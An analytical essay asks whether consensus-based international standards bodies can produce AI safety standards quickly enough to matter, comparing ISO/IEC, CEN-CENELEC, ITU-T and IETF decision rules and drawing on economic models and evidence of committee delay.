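# Can consensus-based international bodies set AI safety standards fast enough to matter?

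## What standards bodies do, and the argument that they are too slow for AI

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets common rules, methods or requirements for repeated use. Standards let a traveller use one bank card in most countries and read the dashboard of a hired car abroad, according to *Consumers and Standards*, an introductory guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some standards fix a product's dimensions or the limits it must stay within. Others set out a test method, or tell a company how to manage a hazard such as food contamination without specifying the product itself. ISO's definition also requires consensus, meaning general agreement among the parties concerned, with no important party still opposed on a substantial point. Consensus need not mean unanimity, and other bodies interpret the term differently.

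ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, rather than governments. Many of these bodies are part of their country's government or have a mandate from it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, covers telecommunications. ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes their AI standards. ISO created SC 42 in 2017, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Forty-five countries take part and another 25 observe, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

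The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, also matter here. Both have roots in engineering rather than in national delegations. Europe's national standards bodies work together through CEN and, for electrical matters, CENELEC. In 2021 the two set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards that support the EU's AI Act. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, the committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), called this the biggest standardisation effort in Europe to date, with more than 140 experts on the committee and an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 more in the national committees that mirror it.

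### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law requires it or a contract includes it, according to *What are Standards?*, a guide from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Lawmakers and the parties to contracts therefore decide whether a standard is binding.

ISO's guide describes three ways for a law to refer to a standard. The law can name a particular edition. It can name the standard and require compliance with the latest edition, which gives the standards body some control over the law's content. Or it can point to an official register and presume that anyone who follows a listed standard complies with the law.

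The EU uses standards to fill in the detail of its laws. Legislators set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for meeting them. If the Commission finds a standard good enough, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. Companies remain free to ignore a harmonised standard, but a product that follows one is presumed to comply, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a public authority must then show that it does not. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, offers this presumption both for high-risk systems (AI in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants) and for general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones. The standards now being drafted cover only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead,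 but following it does not bring the presumption.

Where no law requires a standard, buyers drive its adoption. A government can write a standard into its purchasing rules, as the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends, and a company can require its suppliers to hold a certificate from an independent auditor. The main candidate in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI risks. Companies including Anthropic have begun to use it, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described it as an exception to generally low adoption of AI standards. They also saw a problem with certifying the models themselves, which developers update so often that a certificate may soon lose its value. Certifying the organisation may make more sense. AI also lacks an obvious buyer with the power to insist on a standard. A dominant retail chain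 can force a requirement on thousands of suppliers, but the customers for a general-purpose model are spread across every sector and none has that kind of leverage.

Even a successful certification may not satisfy a regulator. The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard.

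### Standards that firms want, and standards that need a push

Firms mostly adopt interoperability standards, which let products from different makers work together, without enforcement because a compatible product reaches a larger market. A railway company that ignores the common gauge, for example, cannot connect its track to other companies' lines.

Safety standards work differently because the harm they prevent falls largely on other people. Economists call this an externality, and pollution is the usual example. A firm that spends money to reduce the harm bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Many firms will therefore adopt a strict safety standard only under outside pressure, from regulators, customers or fear for their reputation.

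AI mostly needs safety standards rather than compatibility standards. Roberts and Ziosi point out that, except for open-source models, one company's system rarely has to work with another's, so there is little demand for compatibility standards. This helps explain why, according to their interviewees, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standards work. The interviewees said these companies had no tradition of such work and little incentive to learn it. Hallensleben says the large developers are competing for market position and do not want their engineers sitting in committees. Both explanations are probably right, and neither involves the voting rules of standards bodies.

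The distinction also weakens the popular argument that a nimble new body could do for AI safety what the IETF did for the internet. In the internet's early years, ISO tried to write the networking standards and largely failed, while the newer and nimbler IETF succeeded. But the IETF was writing interoperability standards, which its users needed in order to be on the network at all. A new AI safety body would be fast, but users would not need its standards in the same way.

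Developers themselves have some interest in common safety rules, because a company that sells in thirty countries would rather pass one audit than thirty. The International Chamber of Commerce rightly emphasizes this. However, their interest is in having a single standard, not necessarily a strict one.

### The argument in four premises

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the obvious candidates for standardisation are evaluations and risk thresholds. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. For example, the safety benchmarks of MLCommons, an engineering consortium, give every developer the same test so that outsiders can compare the results. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must act. A developer might commit not to release a model that gives a novice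 substantial help in making a biological weapon until it has added safeguards that block such help. The threshold depends on the evaluation because a company cannot act on a threshold without a reliable way to tell when a model has crossed it.

The case that standards bodies are too slow to help with either can be laid out like this:

1. International AI safety standards will come from bodies that decide by consensus.
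2. These bodies take years to produce a standard.
3. Evaluation methods and risk thresholds go out of date sooner than that.
4. The decision rule is a main cause of the delay, so another rule would be faster without losing what gives a standard its value.

The first three premises are enough to conclude that the standards will arrive too late. The fourth adds an explanation for the delay and a remedy. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth could be more pessimistic than the people who want to change the voting rules.

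Premise 1 is partly true by definition. If a standard must rest on consensus, as ISO and IEC define it, then international AI safety standards can come only from consensus-based bodies. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this narrow sense, but they also mention a wider one, from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which counts any rules that an expert body sets and firms follow in practice. In the wider sense the premise is open to doubt, because government AI safety institutes and industry groups already publish testing guidance that works much like a standard. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people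 familiar with the plan as saying that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed authority modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet specified what enforcement powers the authority would have. It might well work quickly, but its standards would be rules that three American companies wrote for themselves, which is far from an international standard.

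Premise 2 is well supported. ISO's guide, whose figures date from around 2012, gives an average of about three years to develop a standard. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months for an ISO standard. The process takes longer in Europe, where the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider these still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

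Hallensleben argues that technical standardisation can often move somewhat faster than legislation because it has the experts that parliaments lack. Governments, which generally do not decide by consensus at home, are also criticised for falling behind AI. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*).

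Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the standard contains. A standard that prescribes a particular test will become outdated when the test does, but one that requires a company to test before release, record the results and name someone responsible for acting on them could last through several generations of models. Roberts and Ziosi base their recommendation on this difference. They think formal bodies should keep to well-established, "trailing-edge" matters and leave "leading-edge" testing methods to consortia and safety institutes, which can revise them quickly. The proposal is sensible, but accepting it means accepting most of premise 3, because the tests and thresholds determine whether a dangerous model is released. Their evidence also comes from a single case, standards for fairness in language models, which they do not present as representative of all AI governance.

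Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument because it makes two claims, both open to challenge. The first is that the decision rule causes the delay. The people closest to the process name several other causes. Hallensleben writes that standards work in a new field usually starts only once the technology has settled down, and generative AI has not. When he wrote, in late 2024, he thought model capabilities might be starting to level off. They did not, so by his reasoning the wait continues. He adds that the existing work programme already fully occupied the available experts. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers who joined partway through and reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed, which was an unintended result of efforts to make the process more inclusive. This last cause does involve consensus, because a near-agreement is easier to reopen than a recorded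 vote, but the others would remain under any decision rule.

If consensus is part of what makes governments willing to cite standards, a faster rule that drops it could produce standards that fewer governments want to use. That would undercut the second claim, that a faster rule would sacrifice nothing important. Standards bodies have no electorate, and Hallensleben traces their legitimacy to including everyone a standard affects and seeking agreement among them, though he admits that inclusion is patchy in practice. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted specialists on Big Tech salaries, who give 80 hours a week to standards, with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Concern about who writes the AI Act's standards, and how openly, has reached the European Ombudsman, whose *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is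 dated 27 November. Consensus can also reduce quality, as IRENA's guide acknowledges, because a text that everyone can accept may lack the clarity or detail that some of them wanted.

### What it would mean for a standard to matter

"Fast enough to matter" has no single deadline, because a standard can matter in at least three ways, and each has its own clock.

A standard can shape what AI developers do, but the pace of the technology determines whether it arrives in time. Developers are already ahead of the standards bodies, with their own safety frameworks and testing methods. A late standard could still bring slower firms up to the practice of the leading ones, but it would be unlikely to change what the leaders do.

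A standard can give the law something to refer to. Its deadline then depends on the legislature, and legislatures are slow too. The AI Act became law in 2024, the EU amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A testing standard published in 2028 would be too late for engineers who tested a model in 2026, but a regulator bringing a case in 2029 could still use it, provided its tests still worked.

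A standard can also bind rival states to the same rule, which is what people usually want when they ask for international standards for dangerous AI, but no standard does this alone. The closest mechanism is the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which requires member states to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. This duty applies only when a state regulates, so a government that leaves its AI developers alone can ignore AI standards without breaching the agreement. A state that does regulate can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. The agreement counts national security as a legitimate purpose, and governments clearly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

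There is political interest in common rules. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes both as bodies for assessing evidence and building shared agreement. Neither can impose a rule on a state that does not want one. Even if a standards committee finished its work in six months, it would still have to wait for the governments of rival states to accept the result.

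## What "consensus" means in different bodies

According to Premise 4, the consensus rule makes standards slow, but standards bodies do not share a single rule. Under one ITU procedure, a single government can stop a text. At ISO and IEC, a draft can pass with a quarter of the votes against it, and IETF working groups deliberately do not count votes. All of these bodies call their process consensus, so dropping consensus would change a lot in some and very little in others.

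### ISO and IEC: agreement first, then a vote

ISO and IEC take their definition of consensus from Guide 2, their 2004 vocabulary for standards work. It requires "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN and CENELEC have the same definition. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* compares it with unanimity, which is stricter because it means that nobody votes against.

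Under the *Directives*, the joint rulebook of ISO and IEC, a committee's leaders, chiefly its chair, decide which interests are important and when opposition counts as sustained (ISO/IEC, 2026). An objection counts as sustained opposition only if its supporters have stated it at a minuted meeting and kept to it, if they form an important part of the interests concerned, and if it conflicts with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If resolving it would upset agreement on the rest of the document, they can record the objection and move on, though the objectors can appeal. A chair who is still unsure whether a revised draft has consensus can ask the participating members, the countries that have signed up to take an active part in the committee. A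 two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.

The chair has no vote but has a lot of influence over how fast a draft moves. The rules allow one chair to circulate a third draft to win over a few unhappy countries, and another to decide that the committee has discussed the draft enough. Participating members have eight weeks to object to a chair's plan to send a draft forward, and objections from two of them are enough to force a discussion at a meeting, which can delay the draft but not stop it.

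### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard passes through six stages, sometimes after a preliminary one in which a committee explores an idea that is not yet ripe.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible proposer asks for a new standard | Two thirds of participating members voting, and four or five of them willing to supply experts | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
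| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the working group | None |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | Two ballot tests | 12-week vote |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same two tests | 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | None | Up to 6 weeks |

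An ISO standard that needs only one committee draft spends 38 weeks in votes and comment periods. This can fall to 20 weeks if the chair skips the committee stage and the draft passes the enquiry vote without technical changes, which allows it to go straight to publication. Since the average ISO standard takes about three years, most of the time goes on writing, answering comments and redrafting. Committees do much of that work to reach consensus, so the consensus rule may still slow the process. But a lower voting threshold would probably save little time unless it also led committees to stop trying to resolve objections before the vote.

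Until October 2026, committees worked to the 18-, 24- and 36-month tracks that Roberts and Ziosi described. In a circular dated 1 May, ISO (2026) announced a single limit to replace them. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the central office automatically cancels any project that misses its deadline. It also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before that deadline.

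The time limit starts only when the committee accepts the project, and it ends before the final vote. It excludes up to 24 months of preliminary work and any time laboratories spend trying out a method together. A standard could therefore take more than six years without anyone breaking a rule. Under the *Directives*, committees should still set the shortest possible target dates, but a committee that wants to finish in 18 months now has to enforce that deadline itself.

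### The two tests at the ballot

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft must have at least two thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. Any national body can vote, whether or not it participates in the committee. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Suppose that 30 participating members vote on a final draft, 22 for and 8 against, and nobody else votes. Approval is 73%, above two thirds, but the draft fails because 27% of the votes are negative.

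When only participating members vote, the two-thirds test is redundant, because a draft with no more than a quarter of votes against has at least 75% in favour. ISO (2026) simply gives the rule as 75% approval in its August bulletin. The two-thirds test matters when other countries also vote, because it stops them from carrying a draft that too few participating members support. If participating members back a draft by 19 votes to 11 and 20 other countries all vote yes, only 22% of all votes are against, but the draft fails because its support among participating members is 63%, which is below two-thirds.

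Two votes or a missing set of comments can decide a close result. In the first example, two yes votes from outside the committee would bring the no votes to 8 out of 32, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass. It would also pass if one of the eight opponents did not send technical comments, because that would leave 7 no votes out of 29.

The relevant committee for AI is SC 42, which has 45 participating countries. If all of them voted and nobody else did, blocking a standard would take 12 no votes. If only 20 voted, it would take six. No single country, including the United States and China, has a veto at this stage. After a failed final vote, the committee can revise the draft and try again, publish it as a lower-ranking document, or abandon it.

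### Quicker documents and finished texts

ISO and IEC also publish several types of document that rank below International Standards. A Technical Specification is suited to a subject that is still developing, and needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

The Publicly Available Specification, or PAS, is the most interesting for AI. It is meant for urgent market needs, can contain requirements, and passes by simple majority in an eight-week vote. An outside organisation can supply the text, in which case the chair alone can start the vote. SC 42 could thus take a consortium's published method for testing models, with the consortium's permission, and issue it within months even if nearly half of the voting countries objected. ISO and IEC therefore already have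 majority voting. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into something else or withdraw it, but this limit matters little for a test that will need replacing sooner. The drawback is that a PAS is not an International Standard.

A finished document from outside can also become a full International Standard. ISO and IEC had a fast-track procedure for this, and their joint committee for information technology had another, confusingly called PAS transposition, for specifications from approved outside bodies. A single Adoption Process replaced both in October 2026. A consortium that wants to use the process regularly first asks the committee to recognise it as a submitter, which requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week vote. The committee then holds a four-week vote on whether to take up the document, which also requires two thirds, and national bodies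 vote on the text for 12 weeks under the usual two tests. Voting takes 24 weeks in total, or 16 if the consortium is already recognised.

However, the committee cannot edit the text. If the comments show that it needs immediate changes, the process ends, unless the submitter agreed in advance that the document could go back through the normal stages. The Adoption Process is fast because someone else has already drafted the text, and the committee can do little more than accept or refuse it.

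### The IETF: answering objections instead of counting them

The IETF has no formal membership and so no fixed electorate. Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that it is not supposed to run by majority rule. To gauge opinion, a chair asks the people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. *How the IETF works* says the hum shows the direction and strength of opinion without a count. btw.media's *The humming test and the problem of reproducibility* stresses that the hum is also meant to start a conversation. If the chair hears a loud hum in favour and a quiet one against, the next step is to find out what is worrying the quiet group.

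A working group has "rough consensus" once it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every objector. Resnick writes in his section headings that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five for and a hundred against might be. In the first case, the five may have found a technical flaw that nobody has answered. In the second, the hundred may be repeating an objection that the group has already examined and answered. The chair decides whether the objections have been answered.

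That asks a lot of a volunteer. Resnick wrote the document partly because the practice was declining. Many chairs had little experience with large volunteer groups, and participants were getting the impression that consensus meant making bad compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve. The document is non-binding guidance.

The method suits questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a test of a model gives the same result when a second laboratory runs it. A chair could fairly rule that the group had answered an objection about that. But how much help with a biological weapon is too much depends partly on how much risk people should accept, and a chair has no technical basis for telling a government that the group has answered its objection on that point.

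### The ITU: one government, or two

Governments are the ITU's voting members, although companies take part in the work. Its standards arm, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations and approves them through either a traditional or an alternative process. The *Rules of procedure of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* (2022) reserve the traditional process mainly for texts with policy or regulatory implications, and for texts whose scope is in doubt. Most other texts go through the alternative process.

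In the traditional process, a study group of experts and officials first decides that a draft is mature. At least three months before the group's next meeting, ITU-T announces that it will seek approval and asks governments whether the meeting should consider the text. Of the governments that reply, 70% must agree. At the meeting, the decision to approve must be "unopposed", so one government can block a text that every other government supports. A government with milder doubts can abstain, add a note of its reservations to the text, or ask for four more weeks to consider.

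This is unanimity as diplomats usually practise it, in which a text passes unless someone objects. If someone does, the study group can send the text to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which can hold a vote but meets only every four years.

ITU-T (2023) sets out the alternative process in a working document, and ITU-T (2024) confirms that the edition now in force leaves it unchanged. Once a study group agrees that a text is ready, ITU-T opens a four-week "last call". If nobody raises anything more serious than a typing error, the text becomes a Recommendation. Diplomats would call this a silence procedure, in which a text takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* reported that the new process had cut the time from the study group's consent to approval to as little as 10 weeks, and that it produced more than 100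 Recommendations in 2001, its first year. But a silence procedure treats a government that never read the text as having agreed with it, whereas at ISO a country that does not vote is not counted.

If someone comments, experts revise the text, which then goes to either a second review of three weeks or a study group meeting. At the meeting, members try to reach unopposed agreement. If they can't, the text still passes unless two or more governments oppose it.

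A single country can still veto a text, because any government at the meeting can declare that it has policy or regulatory implications. The text then moves to the traditional process, where one opponent is enough to block it. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, since a Recommendation on when a model is too dangerous to release would have regulatory implications on any reading and would face the veto from the start. A purely technical test method would have a better chance, but any government at the meeting could still block it.

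### CEN and CENELEC: votes weighted by size

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also require "every effort" to reach unanimity before any decision, under their *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). If that fails, members vote, and votes on European standards are weighted. In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and at least 71% of the weighted votes. The voting rules contain no separate formula for joint committees such as JTC 21, which writes the AI Act standards.

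Since July 2023, CEN and CENELEC have counted votes twice on standards requested by the European Commission, once for all members and once for those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg 2022/2480* (2023) describes. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a text passes if the EEA members approve it, even if the full membership rejects it. If the EEA members reject a text that the full membership approves, the technical committee has two weeks to discuss the problem and make a recommendation. The matter then goes to CEN's technical board, and if the board cannot agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. Members from outside the EEA, such as the British and Turkish bodies, can influence the drafting of an AI Act standard, but their votes cannot secure or block its approval.

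Weighting votes by population gives large countries something close to a shared veto. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the EEA's people, so they could jointly stop a text in CEN even if every other country supported it.

A European vote also binds the members who lose it more tightly than an ISO vote does. A member normally has to adopt an approved European standard as its own national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. From the start of a European project, members also may not publish a conflicting national standard without permission. Slow agreement in Europe can therefore hold back a country that would have moved sooner alone. For safety and health emergencies, members can vote on an amendment to a European standard under a procedure that must finish within four months. This shows that weighted voting can be fast when the change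 is small and everyone accepts that it is urgent.

IEEE, whose voters are individuals or companies instead of countries, also requires a large majority on its drafts, usually given as 75%.

### Why the bodies keep consensus

ISO and IEC call consensus "a necessary condition" for standards that people will accept and widely use. They offer no evidence for this, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. ISO cannot make anyone use a standard, so a country that loses a vote can ignore the result, and a standard that several large economies ignore does not serve its purpose. The European rules support this reasoning, since CEN and CENELEC can outvote a member without this risk because their members have promised in advance to apply the outcome.

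Trade law provides another reason. The special status that the World Trade Organization (WTO) gives to international standards raises the question of what makes a standard international. The WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade has set out six principles for answering it:

- transparency, so that outsiders can see what a body is working on
- openness to participants from all WTO members
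- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance to what markets and regulators need
- coherence, which means avoiding overlap with other bodies' standards
- a development dimension, meaning real opportunities for poorer countries to take part

ISO and IEC present their procedures as safeguarding these principles. Those procedures let a standard pass even when a quarter of the voters oppose it, so the WTO's version of consensus evidently does not require unanimity either. The trade agreement is looser still, because a note to its definition of a standard extends the agreement to documents not based on consensus. A body that moved to simple majority voting would weaken its claim to be writing international standards, but it would probably not lose it altogether. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have more trouble with openness than with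 consensus.

### From one veto to a bare majority

The procedures can be ranked by the smallest opposition that can block a text. Where the rule counts countries equally, the last column gives the number needed to block a text if 45 countries vote, the number that participate in SC 42.

| Procedure | What can stop a text | Out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T traditional process | One government | 1 |
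| ITU-T alternative process | Two governments, or one that invokes regulatory implications | 2 (or 1) |
| ISO/IEC International Standard | More than a quarter of the votes | 12 |
| CENELEC European standard | More than 29% of the weighted votes, or half the members voting | – |
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | More than a third of the votes | 16 |
| CEN European standard | Countries with more than 35% of the voting population, or more than 45% of the votes | – |
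| ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification | Half the votes | 23 |

In the table, IEEE belongs next to the ISO/IEC International Standard. The IETF does not belong in the table, because consensus there depends on whether the group has answered an objection, regardless of how many people hold it.

SC 42 works in the middle and lower rows, where no country has a veto and a simple majority can already issue a temporary specification, so abolishing the veto would not help it. An agreement among governments on when frontier models are too dangerous to release would start in the top row, where one country's refusal can block a decision.

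## Delay: why agreement takes longer when more is at stake

Standards committees spend far more time drafting and arguing than voting, and economists have tried to explain why the arguments last so long. Most of their work concerns compatibility standards, where firms want a common design but each prefers its own. In their models, delay grows with the gap between what the winner and the loser get. The voting rule also affects delay, but how much depends on whether the winners can compensate the losers.

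### Waiting for the other side to give way

Suppose two firms bring rival designs to a committee that needs both of them to agree. Each would rather have the other's design than no standard, so each waits, hoping the other will give way first. Economists call this a war of attrition. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this kind of committee with a market in which one firm commits to a design and the others follow. The committee is slower but more likely to get everyone onto the same design, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. Letting firms go ahead alone while the committee negotiates improves the result further.

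In that model the firms know everything about each other's designs, so they learn nothing by waiting, and on average they would do better to toss a coin at the start. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, instead assume that each firm knows how good its own design is but not how good its rival's is. The winner's payoff is W times the quality of the chosen design, and the loser's is L times that quality. They define vested interest, v, as (W − L)/L, so if the winner gets 1.5 for every 1 that the loser gets, v is 0.5.

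A firm that holds out longer postpones its payoff, but it may win if its rival gives up in the meantime. Winning is worth more to a firm with a good design, so that firm waits longer. The firm with the worse design therefore gives up first and the better design wins, but the delay is a significant drawback.

The model gives an exact time at which a firm with a design of quality q gives up:

t(q) = (v/r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)]

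Here r is the rate at which the firms discount the future, μ is the average quality of all possible designs, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from designs better than q. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and the weaker of the two designs has a quality of 0.5. If the winner gets 10% more than the loser, the weaker firm gives up after about three and a half months. If the winner gets 50% more, it gives up after 17 months. The delay shrinks to zero as the gap does, so a committee whose members don't much mind whose proposal wins can reach consensus with almost no delay.

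The formula also implies that firms twice as impatient settle in half the time. Meeting more often would not help much, because the delay depends on how long each side is willing to hold out. According to the IEC's annual report for 1994, which Farrell and Simcoe cite, the time for approval and publication had fallen by 60%, while the time for preparing and developing the technical content had stayed about the same.

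Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant, who cannot judge the designs but can end the contest by picking one at random. In the example with a 50% gap, the best time to do this is also 17 months in. Before then, waiting still eliminates poor designs quickly enough to justify the delay. Afterwards, both remaining designs are fairly good, so it matters less which one wins. In the model, firms with poor designs do not hold out for the random pick, because a rival that has lasted 17 months probably has a good design, which they would rather adopt than win with their own.

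In practice, the neutral party could be a member with the casting vote, a customer large enough to impose a choice, or a government agency that will decide by a certain date if the industry has not. The agency's deadline works because it ends in a decision, whereas ISO's new 36-month limit ends in cancellation, and Farrell and Simcoe doubt that this kind of threat would work. Unless members can commit to accepting no standard, they can start again, knowing more about each other's resolve. Firms that know they have strong designs would oppose a coin toss, so a committee would need to agree on the rule before it saw any proposals.

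### When delay is a useful search

In a war of attrition the loser gets nothing for giving way, but committee members often bargain by changing a design to suit an opponent or promising to license a patent cheaply. Simcoe's model in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) allows for such bargaining.

Each member of his committee sponsors one proposal. In every round, each member pays a small cost to take part and draws a new version of its design at random, keeping it only if it is better. The member with the best proposal then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which can include concessions to the others. The standard passes if everyone accepts, and otherwise there is another round.

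Two quantities determine how long agreement takes. The first, ω (omega), is the private benefit of winning, which is what the sponsor of the chosen proposal gains beyond what everyone gains from a good standard, such as royalties, reaching the market first, or not having to redesign its product. The second, γ (gamma), is the efficiency of concessions, the fraction of what the giver gives up that reaches the receiver as a benefit. At 1, a concession is as good as cash, and at 0 it is worthless to the receiver. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust law, so in practice gamma is below 1.

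Some delay in this model is useful, because the next round may produce a better design. Even a single owner of all the proposals would keep searching until the likely improvement no longer justified another round. The committee stops at the same point if omega is zero, because then nobody cares whose proposal wins, or if gamma is 1, because the winner can then fully compensate the losers. It searches for too long only if members have rival interests and the winner cannot fully compensate the losers.

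Suppose that settling now on firm A's design, rather than negotiating for another round, would make A better off by 15 and firm B worse off by 10. Together they would gain 5, so they should settle. If A can transfer value to B without loss, it gives B 10 and keeps 5. But if half of any concession is wasted, A has to give up 20 for B to receive 10. That is more than A gains from settling, so the committee negotiates for another round.

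Raising omega generally lengthens the delay, and does so by more when gamma is low. If members are impatient, however, raising omega can shorten the delay, because they lose more by waiting when the prize is larger, and this can outweigh the extra rivalry. A longer search should lead to a better standard, though Simcoe notes that it may not if concessions spoil the design. He also finds that adding members can reduce the excess delay. In a committee with many sponsors, each has only a small chance that a later round will favour its own proposal, so it has less reason to hold out.

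### What happened at the IETF

Changes in the IETF let Simcoe test the model. Simcoe (2006), in *Delay and de jure standardization*, reports that 21 people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986 and that its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 by 2001. Most early members were academics and government researchers. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001, as companies began to build products on the IETF's standards.

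For the later study, Simcoe collected the drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003 and counted the days from each draft's first version to its last. To measure how commercial a group was, he calculated what share of the organisations that had posted to its mailing list in the previous year had commercial internet addresses. He called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial groups might have been slow because they had harder technical problems, so Simcoe compared standards with other IETF documents that describe an idea or give advice without endorsing anything. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Simcoe used them to estimate how long the process took when little was at stake, then measured how much the gap in time between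 them and standards widened as groups became more commercial.

Standards took 774 days on average, and documents without endorsement took 595. As the private-sector share rose from 60% to 100%, standards took steadily longer, while the time for the other documents hardly changed. In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard. This share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about eight months. His other estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or about four months to a year in total. Comparing documents within the same working group gave an estimate of 5.4 days per point.

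As the model predicts, delays were longest for the protocols closest to applications such as instant messaging, where companies were innovating fastest and had products to protect. Simcoe also expected academic and non-profit authors to take longer, because they have less to trade with large companies. In the main estimate, their standards took about five months longer, relative to other documents. When he compared documents within the same group, the gap fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

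This is good evidence that commercial rivalry slows a consensus body down, but rivalry does not explain most of the IETF's slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer with each year that passed. Documents without endorsement, which firms had little reason to fight over, took 31 days longer each year, about three fifths of the increase for standards. Something else was slowing the IETF too, perhaps its growth or the increasing complexity of the internet.

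The eight-month figure also rests on a correlation with commercialisation. The comparison group removes causes of delay that affected both kinds of document equally. But if reviewers became more careful with standards in particular, because more companies now depended on them, some of the eight months would come from that extra care and not from rivalry. The study covers one organisation, its data stop with drafts from 2003, and all the standards are for interoperability. A company that loses an argument at the IETF usually still wants its products to work on the internet, so it has a reason to settle that a company facing a costly safety rule may lack.

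There is a more basic problem with the claim that the decision rule causes the delay. The IETF used rough consensus throughout, so Simcoe could show that higher stakes slowed the process under that rule, but not that a vote would have been faster. A case Farrell and Simcoe mention suggests that voting might not always be faster. An IEEE committee on short-range wireless networking disbanded after three years because two rival groups of companies could not agree on a protocol. No single company had a veto, but each group was large enough to block the other.

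### The cost of being outvoted

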